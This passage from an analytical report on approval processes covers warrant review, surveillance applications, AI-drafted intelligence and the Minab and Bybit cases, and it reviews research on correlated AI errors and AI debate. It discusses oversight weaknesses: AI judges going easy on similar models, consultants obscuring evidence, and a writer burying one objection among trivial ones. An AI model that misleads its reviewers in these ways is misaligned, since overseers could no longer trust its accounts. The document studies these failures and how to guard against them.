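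Mistaken approvals are especially hard to count under the probable cause standard. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges gave the level of certainty they thought it required, and their answers averaged about 45% and ranged from 10% to 90%. At that standard, an approval may have been correct even if the search finds nothing, so judges can't learn much from a single failed search. Most don't seem to hear about failures either, so they get very little of the feedback that helped the laboratory guessers. De Figueiredo and colleagues found no procedure that leads judges to check what their warrants turned up. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69% of them.

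The differences between judges are more informative than the average. Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%. If two judges see a similar mix of applications and each application has a right answer, their error rates must add up to at least the gap between their approval rates. With a gap of 20 points, at least one of them is wrong in 10% or more of cases. The figures don't show whether the lenient judge approves too many applications or the strict one too few.

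The mix may not be quite the same, however. Judges take turns on duty, and several officers told the researchers they sometimes held back an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. This would matter in the ministry too, because if a request needs approval from any two of five officials, whoever submits it can start with the two who ask the fewest questions.

Some court officials told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that the shortest reviews may occur because a judge has already read and denied an earlier version, or because an officer has filed several applications with the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations by leaving out resubmissions and near-identical affidavits. They also left out simple categories, such as blood tests for drunk driving. These exclusions changed the results little.

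The Utah judiciary still disputes the study. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants*, 2026) that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. That average is compatible with a median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews can raise the average well above the median. Earlier state data reported by Utah Public Radio showed the same pattern. The average was about eight minutes, although judges approved nearly 60% of warrants in under three minutes.

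The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess. Some judges had said the software threw them out mid-review, which might have restarted the clock. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none, but concede that their version of the data probably wouldn't show it.

Electronic filing may have made the problem worse. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that having to find a judge and answer questions used to discourage officers from seeking weak warrants. Applications in Utah rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020, although the growth of digital evidence could also explain the increase. Approvals were already quick before electronic filing, though. The 84 warrant proceedings observed in a study published in 1985 had a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. Electronic filing seems to have changed the number of requests more than the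 attention each one gets. AI agents are likely to increase the number further, because they can produce requests with almost no effort.

### Secret surveillance applications

A criminal suspect can challenge a warrant later if the case comes to court, but people under surveillance as suspected agents of a foreign power usually can't. In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves such surveillance in secret after hearing only from the government, so the court depends even more heavily on what the government's application includes.

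Many people have to agree before an application reaches the court. An FBI agent writes a request, and supervisors and lawyers at several levels of the bureau approve it. A Justice Department attorney turns it into an application, which the agent checks for accuracy and another department official usually reviews. The FBI's director or deputy director then signs a certification, the attorney general or a designated deputy approves the application, and a judge makes the final decision. Nearly all of the people who sign depend on facts that one agent has gathered.

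In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. All four had passed every stage of approval despite containing significant errors or omissions. National Review quotes the report's count of at least 17 of these. Adding signers did not help enough, because none of them had a separate account to compare with the agent's.

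To determine whether the Page case was unusual, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 other applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. Under the Woods Procedures, an agent must keep a file with a document to support every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor must confirm that the file is complete. The bureau couldn't find the original files for four of the applications, and the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts.

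The department then reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court. It considered only four of the errors material. In another 209 instances, the file lacked a supporting document that the FBI later found elsewhere. Across more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 files were missing, destroyed or incomplete.

Lawfare said these findings might mean that such errors were routine, which would in some ways be more worrying than a vendetta against Page. If ordinary applications have similar faults, carelessness becomes a better explanation for the omissions about Page, although someone could also have taken advantage of it.

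The count of four material errors in 29 applications rests on the judgement of the department that had filed them. The Inspector General did not make its own judgement of which errors were material. The audit also compared statements with the documents meant to support them, so it would not find a fact that the agent had left out of both the application and the file. The much deeper inquiry into the Page applications did find omissions, so the audit's lower count of serious problems is weak evidence of how often ordinary applications leave out something important.

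### Accuracy checks and outside advocates

The FBI adopted the Woods Procedures in 2001 in response to the court's complaints about errors in 75 applications. The Reiss Center's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020) describes them as an internal process to make up for the lack of an opposing side.

The procedures give limited protection against omission. Agents must search FBI records for any criminal investigation of the target and for any past or present relationship in which the target acted as a source for the bureau. An application could easily leave these facts out, and the procedures list them in advance, much as the better medical prompt listed what a note must contain. For anything not on the list, the court depends on the agent to recognise that a fact matters and include it.

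A supervisor also had to sign the file, certifying that they had reviewed it and that it supported every statement, but the Inspector General found that the files generally held no evidence of how thorough these reviews had been. The FBI and the department agreed to all ten of the audit's recommendations, and policy changes they had made by July 2021 were enough to close five.

Since 2015 the court has also been able to appoint independent lawyers from outside the government, known as *amici curiae* or friends of the court, mainly when a case raises a new or significant question of law. These lawyers give the court an opposing view on how to read the statute. They help much less when a routine application omits a fact, because the court is unlikely to appoint anyone, and a lawyer who saw only the application would miss the fact too. Bills in Congress have proposed changing how the court appoints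 these lawyers and what information they can see.

Congress has let a different part of the same law lapse. Section 702 allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. It expired on 12 June 2026 with the rest of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains. Applications like those for Page continue because they fall under other titles, and the court can still appoint advocates. Collection under Section 702 has also continued, under a one-year certification from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In mid-November Congress had not decided whether to restore the section through the annual defence bill.

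Much of the argument over renewal is about whether agencies should need a warrant, and therefore a judge's approval, before they search that collection for Americans' messages. In Utah and in the Page case, a judge's approval offered limited protection when the only account came from the people who wanted the search, so the value of a warrant requirement would depend a good deal on who informs the judge and what they say.

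### AI in official papers

Officials make many decisions based on papers written by their staff, and AI now drafts some of those papers. The most clearly documented use at the Pentagon is for reports to Congress. Hale reported that officials there have openly said they generate these reports with AI. The weekly user figures for GenAI.mil don't show how many users were drafting papers for a decision.

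In Britain, the Cabinet Office developed Redbox, a tool named after the red boxes in which ministers receive their papers. Civil servants have used it to summarise documents and draft briefings. A minister may approve or refuse something based on a briefing, so a briefing is closer to what a signer reads than a report to Congress is.

Other accounts, such as *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), describe what officials might do. Canter worked as an action officer in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, preparing papers and briefings for senior leaders. Canter writes that action officers do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956, and that agencies could automate much of it, from assigning a task to following up on the decision. Canter also warns that too much automation would weaken the staff's critical thinking and break the chain of human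 accountability.

This is consistent with GenAI.mil having 2 million users if people use AI to write individual paragraphs while the paper still goes from office to office as before. Each office can then object, and a colleague who knows the subject may notice what a draft leaves out.

None of this shows that an official has approved a particular action because of an omission in an AI-written paper. The military incidents in the next section come closer. For ordinary paperwork, an agency could look for such cases by keeping the AI's draft, the signed version and the source documents together, and recording when each official opened them. Utah's system already records the opening and decision times for warrants, but finding out what a draft left out would also require the source documents.

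## Case reports: three approvals that rested on a wrong account

In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, people took, or prepared to take, a serious action based on a wrong account. An AI chatbot helped write the account of a Chinese ship's cargo. Whether AI contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is contested. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit is the clearest example of several signers failing together, though it involved no AI summary.

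### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The officers involved knew what a boarding was, but they had to rely on an intelligence report for the reason to board this ship. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN article that broke the story, the report circulated across the military and said that the ship was transporting components of a nuclear weapons program.

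*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion about what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

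Commanders therefore saw a document that, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, was formatted like any other, and they treated it as accurate. Someone who would have questioned a chatbot's answer had little reason to question a report in the usual layout. If the formatting step added no errors, the finished report faithfully summarized the analyst's finding and would have passed a precision test that compared the two. Only someone who checked the intelligence about the cargo could have seen the mistake.

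Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military planes were already in the air. Then officials called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

#### How officials caught the error

According to the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into the report just before the planned operation. They found that the analyst had used AI to help generate it, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. According to Schuler, they took a closer look at the underlying intelligence. People seem to have caught the error by reading the intelligence behind the report, and no account mentions an automated safeguard.

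Nobody has said publicly what made them look. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's story doesn't explain exactly how the error came to light. The answer would help in designing checks. The military may have a rule that someone must re-examine the intelligence before a boarding, in which case the rule worked and is worth copying. Or an official may have become suspicious after learning that a chatbot was involved, which would be an argument for labelling AI-written assessments from the start. It is also possible that one person happened to have doubts and a different duty officer would have let the boarding go ahead. CNN mentions the discovery of AI use before the discovery of the wrong cargo, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but the order of a journalist's sentence is weak evidence.

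Whatever the reason, the officials checked the intelligence very late. They could have read it when the report first circulated, before any aircraft took off. Many people presumably received the report in between, and none of them seems to have stopped it.

#### What is still unclear

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive says the chatbot made up its conclusion. But Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN's sources as saying that the chatbot "fused together" public and secret intelligence, which could also describe a bad inference from genuine documents. The two mistakes call for different remedies. If the chatbot invented the components, requiring a source link for each claim would have exposed the problem, because there would have been no source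 to link to. A bad inference would have linked to real documents, and a reader would have had to understand them to see that they didn't support the conclusion.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term seems right for the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's conclusion, but it fits the commanders less well, since they may not have known that an automated system contributed to the report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, said there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't explain how uncertain their sources are. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

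The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, according to Schuler. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports no immediate comment from Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, though they did not say how many, and that the armed forces have no common standard for catching them.

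### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter that draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

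The request in this case was to strike a listed target, and the description was the US military's record of the building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says the military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old.

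The classification was correct when it was written, but it was out of date by the day of the strike because the building had changed use. The one note that might have corrected it was missing from the file. A commander reading such an entry cannot tell that anything is missing, and here the missing fact was the one most likely to change the decision.

How much the note would have helped depends on its wording, which is not public. The Decoder's headline says the note identified the site as a school, but the article says only that the analyst flagged changes there. A commander would almost certainly have removed the target after reading "this is now a school", but might or might not have asked for new imagery after reading "changes observed at this site".

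#### The disputed role of AI

US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Keating, citing Bloomberg, counts the school among the 1,000 targets that US forces hit that day. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the AI system proposed the school as a target. No account records whether a commander read an AI-written description of the site.

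The omission may well have happened without AI. Officers compiling the list by hand from the same database would have found the same entry, and earlier reviewers of the building had also failed to correct it. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and The Decoder notes that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had identified long-standing deficiencies by 2020.

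Those who argue that AI contributed point mainly to how many targets it let the military strike and how little those targets were checked. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI all played a part. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, leaves out the other causes. Even a system that copies every entry accurately can do harm if people assume from its output that someone has checked the entries.

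The pace of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself explain why nobody caught the error. The military could have done much of the checking before the war began. At ten minutes per target, checking all 1,000 would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 people.

Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, The Decoder reports. It is unclear whether it also carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon programme behind Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Vetting would have caught the error only if the vetters had searched the unconnected tool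 or looked at recent pictures of the site.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The software may well have worked as designed, since passing on a wrong entry is not a malfunction. But Palantir's statement does not address the officials' complaint that people relied too heavily on the system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

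#### Changes since the strike

Keating writes that Palantir has upgraded the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

Whether these changes would have saved the school depends on what data the system can read. If it rechecks the same database, it will find the same naval facility and report the entry as confirmed, which could make a commander more confident in a mistake. Some targeting experts hope for an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to examine. That looks more promising, because a public map would not repeat the database's error.

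The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress to publish the results. By October the investigation had been nearly finished for months, but advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that the findings would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes both details to Bloomberg. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, as Newsweek noted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so the public account of what commanders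 saw still rested on leaks.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, then the largest theft of its kind on record. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer, a form of threshold approval. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets.

Bybit's signers read about the transfer on a web page from Safe, an outside supplier of wallet software. Attackers had altered the page so that it showed the transfer the signers expected, but the instruction they were signing gave the attackers control of the wallet. Every signer saw the same page and signed. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said on a livestream afterwards that he was the last to sign.

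The signers did have a second view of the transaction, because they signed on small separate devices that received the real instruction. But the devices displayed it as code that was very hard to interpret, so the signers had accurate information they could not easily use. An official who opened the access-list update would be in the same position. Wallet makers have since discussed standards for showing transactions in readable form.

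The cryptography ensured that Bybit's wallet would execute exactly the instruction that the signers had signed, and it did. The weakness was that the page the signers read could describe a different instruction. A digital fingerprint of the request doesn't help a signer who can't tell whether it belongs to the request described on the screen.

Requiring more signatures would hardly have helped, because the attackers had to corrupt only one page to deceive everyone who read it.

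Within a week, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit continued to honour customers' withdrawals and said it had replaced the missing funds within days, partly with loans. Two months later, by Zhou's count, only about 4% of the stolen money was frozen.

This is the best established of the three cases because Safe and Bybit agree on the outline, and anyone can confirm what the wallet executed from the public record of cryptocurrency transactions. Safe acknowledged that attackers had compromised one of its developers' machines but said its wallet code was sound. Investigators hired by Bybit found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Responsibility is still disputed. Safe supplied the false page, but Bybit chose to protect a very large sum with signatures that all depended on that page, and it could have had someone decode the instruction with a separate program before signing.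 Both companies had an interest in how outsiders divided the blame.

### Which checks would have helped

The ship's commanders read a false statement, the Minab entry was missing information, and Bybit's signers read about one action while approving another. A check that catches one of these failures can completely miss the other two.

| Check | Chinese ship | Minab | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More signers reading the same account | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help |
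| Going back to the record behind the account | Worked, but late | Would probably have confirmed the error | Would have worked if signers could read the record |
| Consulting a separate source | Might have helped | Would probably have worked | Would have worked |
| Binding the display to the request | No effect | No effect | Would have worked |

The ship and Bybit errors were easier to catch in one respect, because the wrong account could be checked directly against a correct record, and a suspicious reader knew where to find it. In the Minab case, the record behind the account was also wrong. A careful officer could have traced the target back to the official database, found that everything matched, and approved the strike in good faith. To find the analyst's note, the officer would have had to search a different system with no hint that it held anything relevant.

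The entries for a separate source are less certain than the others. A second analyst with the same chatbot might have got the same answer about the cargo. A second check at Minab would have needed recent imagery or a source that recorded the school. At Bybit, a separate program only had to decode the instruction correctly, which is much simpler than judging what a ship is carrying.

In each case the account also looked ordinary. The intelligence report had the standard layout, the school was an established entry on a list, and the Bybit page showed the kind of transfer the company made regularly. Like the applications that Utah's judges approved most quickly, these accounts gave their readers no reason to stop.

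None of the three quite matches the access-list case, in which an AI system describes an action it proposes to take. The ship case comes closest because AI both reached the conclusion and wrote it up, but the chatbot had not proposed boarding the ship. Its answer reached the commanders through an analyst, whose involvement may have made the answer more credible.

### Where the evidence comes from

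The articles about the ship incident all trace back to CNN. Schuler, Raw Story, The Maritime Executive and The Straits Times repeat its account, so they add no evidence beyond CNN's four sources. Those sources may not be independent of one another either, since they could all have heard about the episode from the same internal account. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations of both the ship incident and the Minab strike. Their letter cites public reports and refers to "potential AI-hallucination". IANS notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure.

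Many of the people who supplied the details also had something at stake. An official who talks to a reporter about Minab may prefer to blame old software, a contractor, or a staffing cut that the official opposed. Their accounts may still be true, and the Los Angeles Times's explanation is specific enough for the Pentagon to refute if it is wrong. But their stake is a reason to trust the reported events, such as the note in the unconnected tool, more than anyone's ranking of the causes.

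The bigger problem is that only some cases become public. If a colleague of the analyst had checked the cargo on the first day and deleted the draft, no planes would have taken off and there would probably have been no story. Checks that work early leave little trace, so published cases make human review look worse than it is. Other cases go unreported because nobody connects the damage to a description, and leaving these out makes human review look better than it is. If the Minab missiles had hit an empty building, the analyst's note might still be unread.

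We therefore can't estimate the rate of unsafe approvals from these cases. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days. One known error of this kind among them would be a rate of less than 0.01%, but that figure counts only an error that killed more than a hundred children and drew reporters from several newspapers. The senators asked the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to look for other significant, undisclosed targeting failures. An inspector could estimate the rate properly by drawing a random sample of strikes and comparing each target's description with recent imagery and with every database that mentioned the site.

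## Independent and opposing descriptions: arguments and tests

In the ship, Minab and Bybit cases, the people who approved or prepared the action relied in practice on a single account. A ministry could add a second by commissioning either an independent description or an opposing one. The writer of an independent description works from the original request, has no stake in the outcome and doesn't answer to the requester. The writer of an opposing description is asked to make the strongest accurate case against approval.

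Independent writers mainly protect against mistakes, because one may include what another missed. But a neutral summarizer with three sentences to cover 400 changes has no particular reason to mention the commander's entry, whereas a writer looking for grounds to refuse does.

### How competition between writers could bring out the facts

Adversarial courts and press freedom rest on the belief that rival parties bring out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when that belief is correct if parties can leave facts out but the reader can verify what they do say. A reader who knows what each party wants and what it could have disclosed may not need competition, because she can treat silence as bad news. A reader without that knowledge needs help, which competition can provide if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

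*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the condition for full disclosure, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Suppose the requester's writer wants the access-list update approved and another writer wants it refused. If the update removes a veto, the opposing writer gains by saying so, and if it is harmless, the requester's writer gains by showing that. This avoids the weakness of relying on officials to interpret silence, which requires them to have thought of vetoes beforehand.

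The condition fails if both writers want the same thing. Two departments that would each gain from the update might both describe it without mentioning the commander. The condition also fails if the writer who wants a fact known has no access to it.

Gentzkow and Kamenica use an example of two drug companies to show how much access matters. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either publish a test that tells every patient whether its own drug will work well for them, or publish nothing.

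If neither company publishes its test, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%. If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, because patients who learn that the tested drug won't work well for them turn to the untested one. Each company is better off not publishing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies had colluded to maximise joint sales, they would have published both tests, so competition has left patients worse informed.

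If each company can also test the other's drug, however, each gains by exposing its rival, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition cannot reduce the information revealed if each party, whatever the others do, could reveal as much on its own as all of them could together. For the ministry, this means giving the opposing writer the full request, the document on group C and the agent's earlier steps. An opponent who sees only the requester's description can't object to its omissions, just as the surveillance court's outside lawyers can't object to omissions from the application.

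The proof rests on other assumptions that an approval process could easily violate. The parties must disclose at the same time, because parties who take turns may all keep quiet for fear of provoking further disclosures. They must be able to produce information without effort or expense. The proof also assumes that no party can drown out another with useless messages, but an AI writer could hide one serious objection among forty trivial ones.

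A separate argument for opposing writers applies when information takes effort to find. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 result by Dewatripont and Tirole on experts whose employer can't observe how hard they work and can reward them only according to the final decision. Employing two advocates with opposed interests is then better than employing one neutral expert, because it either produces more information or costs less. For an AI writer, rewards in training take the place of pay, so a model trained to find real objections may search harder than one trained to write balanced summaries.

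The writers' interests also have to be genuinely opposed. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier proof that when two senders have directly opposed interests and enough messages available, full revelation is the only equilibrium. When their interests are only partly opposed, there can be other equilibria that all the senders prefer. If a ministry runs both writers on one model, and the model's developer wants its updates approved, the two texts might disagree on minor points but both omit the same major problem.

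### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose each description of a bad request misses the material consequence 10% of the time, and a signer approves whenever her description misses it. If three signers share one description, it misleads all three in 10% of cases.

If three independent descriptions each have a 10% chance of missing the consequence, two or more miss it in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases, and all three miss it in 0.1³ = 0.1%.

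Now suppose that in 5% of cases a common cause makes every description miss, for example because none of the writers received the document that describes group C's powers. If each writer still misses in 10% of all cases, each must miss in about 5.3% of the remaining cases, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10.

| Descriptions | Two or more of three signers misled | All three misled |
|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all | 10% | 10% |
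| Three, with independent errors | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three, with a common cause in 5% of cases | 5.8% | 5.0% |

The common cause removes nearly all the benefit of unanimity. When errors are independent, requiring all three signers to agree instead of two cuts the share of bad requests that pass from 2.8% to 0.1%. With the common cause, the share falls only from 5.8% to 5.0%. To do much better, a ministry would have to find the missing document, since a fourth writer without it would miss the same cases.

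If every signer reads all three descriptions, only one writer has to mention the veto for everyone to learn of it. A bad request then passes only when all three writers miss the consequence. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.1% even under a 2-of-3 rule, compared with 2.8% when each signer reads a different description. However, each signer has three times as much to read and has to notice a sentence that appears in only one description.

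These figures apply to accidents, but if one interested party controls all three writers, separate descriptions can let through more bad requests than a single shared one, as in the persuasion models.

### How independent different AI models are

Engineers hoped for this kind of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

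Even the least reliable program was right on 99% of the tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while the paper's statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126. Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers had wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who have never met make the same mistakes there.

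AI models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so an AI reviewer may be too lenient with a summarizer that resembles it.

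The newest results suggest the trend has continued. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and pairs erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the usual formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider.

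The common cause in the example above produces a correlation of 0.47, so the example is, if anything, slightly optimistic. At a correlation of 0.56, a common cause of the same kind would mislead two or more signers in about 6.4% of cases and all three in 5.9%.

Giving one model different instructions helps even less than using different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, repeated the older experiment with programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Majority voting among three programs gave only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and 27% when all three came from one model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures coincided most on unusual inputs, which is discouraging because the commander's entry is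 an unusual item in a routine list.

Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two models are independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found, contrary to its hypothesis, that a checker from another model family did not share fewer errors with the original judge. Pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one did help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring error correlation directly and repeating the measurement after every model update.

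Some combinations look more promising. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. But the small models were much less accurate. Adding them to a panel of the three frontier judges and three Gemini models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that the three frontier judges achieved alone. Human writers may be a better source of variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. An aide who writes one of the three descriptions might therefore add more than a third model would, even if the aide makes more mistakes.

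How the ministry combines the descriptions also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A program that merged the descriptions and kept only the points most of them shared could delete the one sentence about the veto. Keeping every point any writer raised would preserve that sentence, but would also keep every false alarm.

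All of these studies tested answers, verdicts, forecasts or code. None measured how often two summarizers omit the same material consequence from a description. Omissions might be less correlated, since what to include in a short text is partly a matter of taste. But it would be unwise to count on this, because consequences that depend on a distant document are hard for every model to spot.

### AI debate and consultancy

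*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method similar to opposing descriptions, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person judges which is right. The method was meant to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Its central assumption was that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

A debate can help a judge because it narrows the dispute. Suppose the requester's writer states that the request changes no one's authority to give orders. The opponent replies that the 400th entry moves a commander to group C. The requester's writer answers that the move follows the standard template, and the opponent quotes the line in a separate manual under which members of group C only receive orders. The official now has to check two lines instead of reading 400 entries and the manual.

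The method has a known weakness, which researchers call the obfuscated argument problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that the honest debater knows must exist but can't locate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a debate format with mathematical guarantees against this, but only for sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where a tiny error in the judge's estimates wouldn't change the answer.

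Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that researchers have assigned to it and that is wrong half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears from nobody else. An official reading a briefing from a writer who wants approval is in much the same position, except that the official often can't ask questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in an early consultancy experiment made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

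Khan and colleagues ran one of the main early tests in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't, much as a summarizer can read a request that signers don't. Debate helped judges more than consultancy did. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used AI judges and a wider range of tasks, also found that debate beat consultancy. According to later papers' summaries of their results, however, debate consistently beat letting the judge answer directly only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

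Two more recent experiments tested people on subjects where many start out with a wrong belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in nearly 900 sessions with GPT-4o. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, using Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after each kind of help.

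| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

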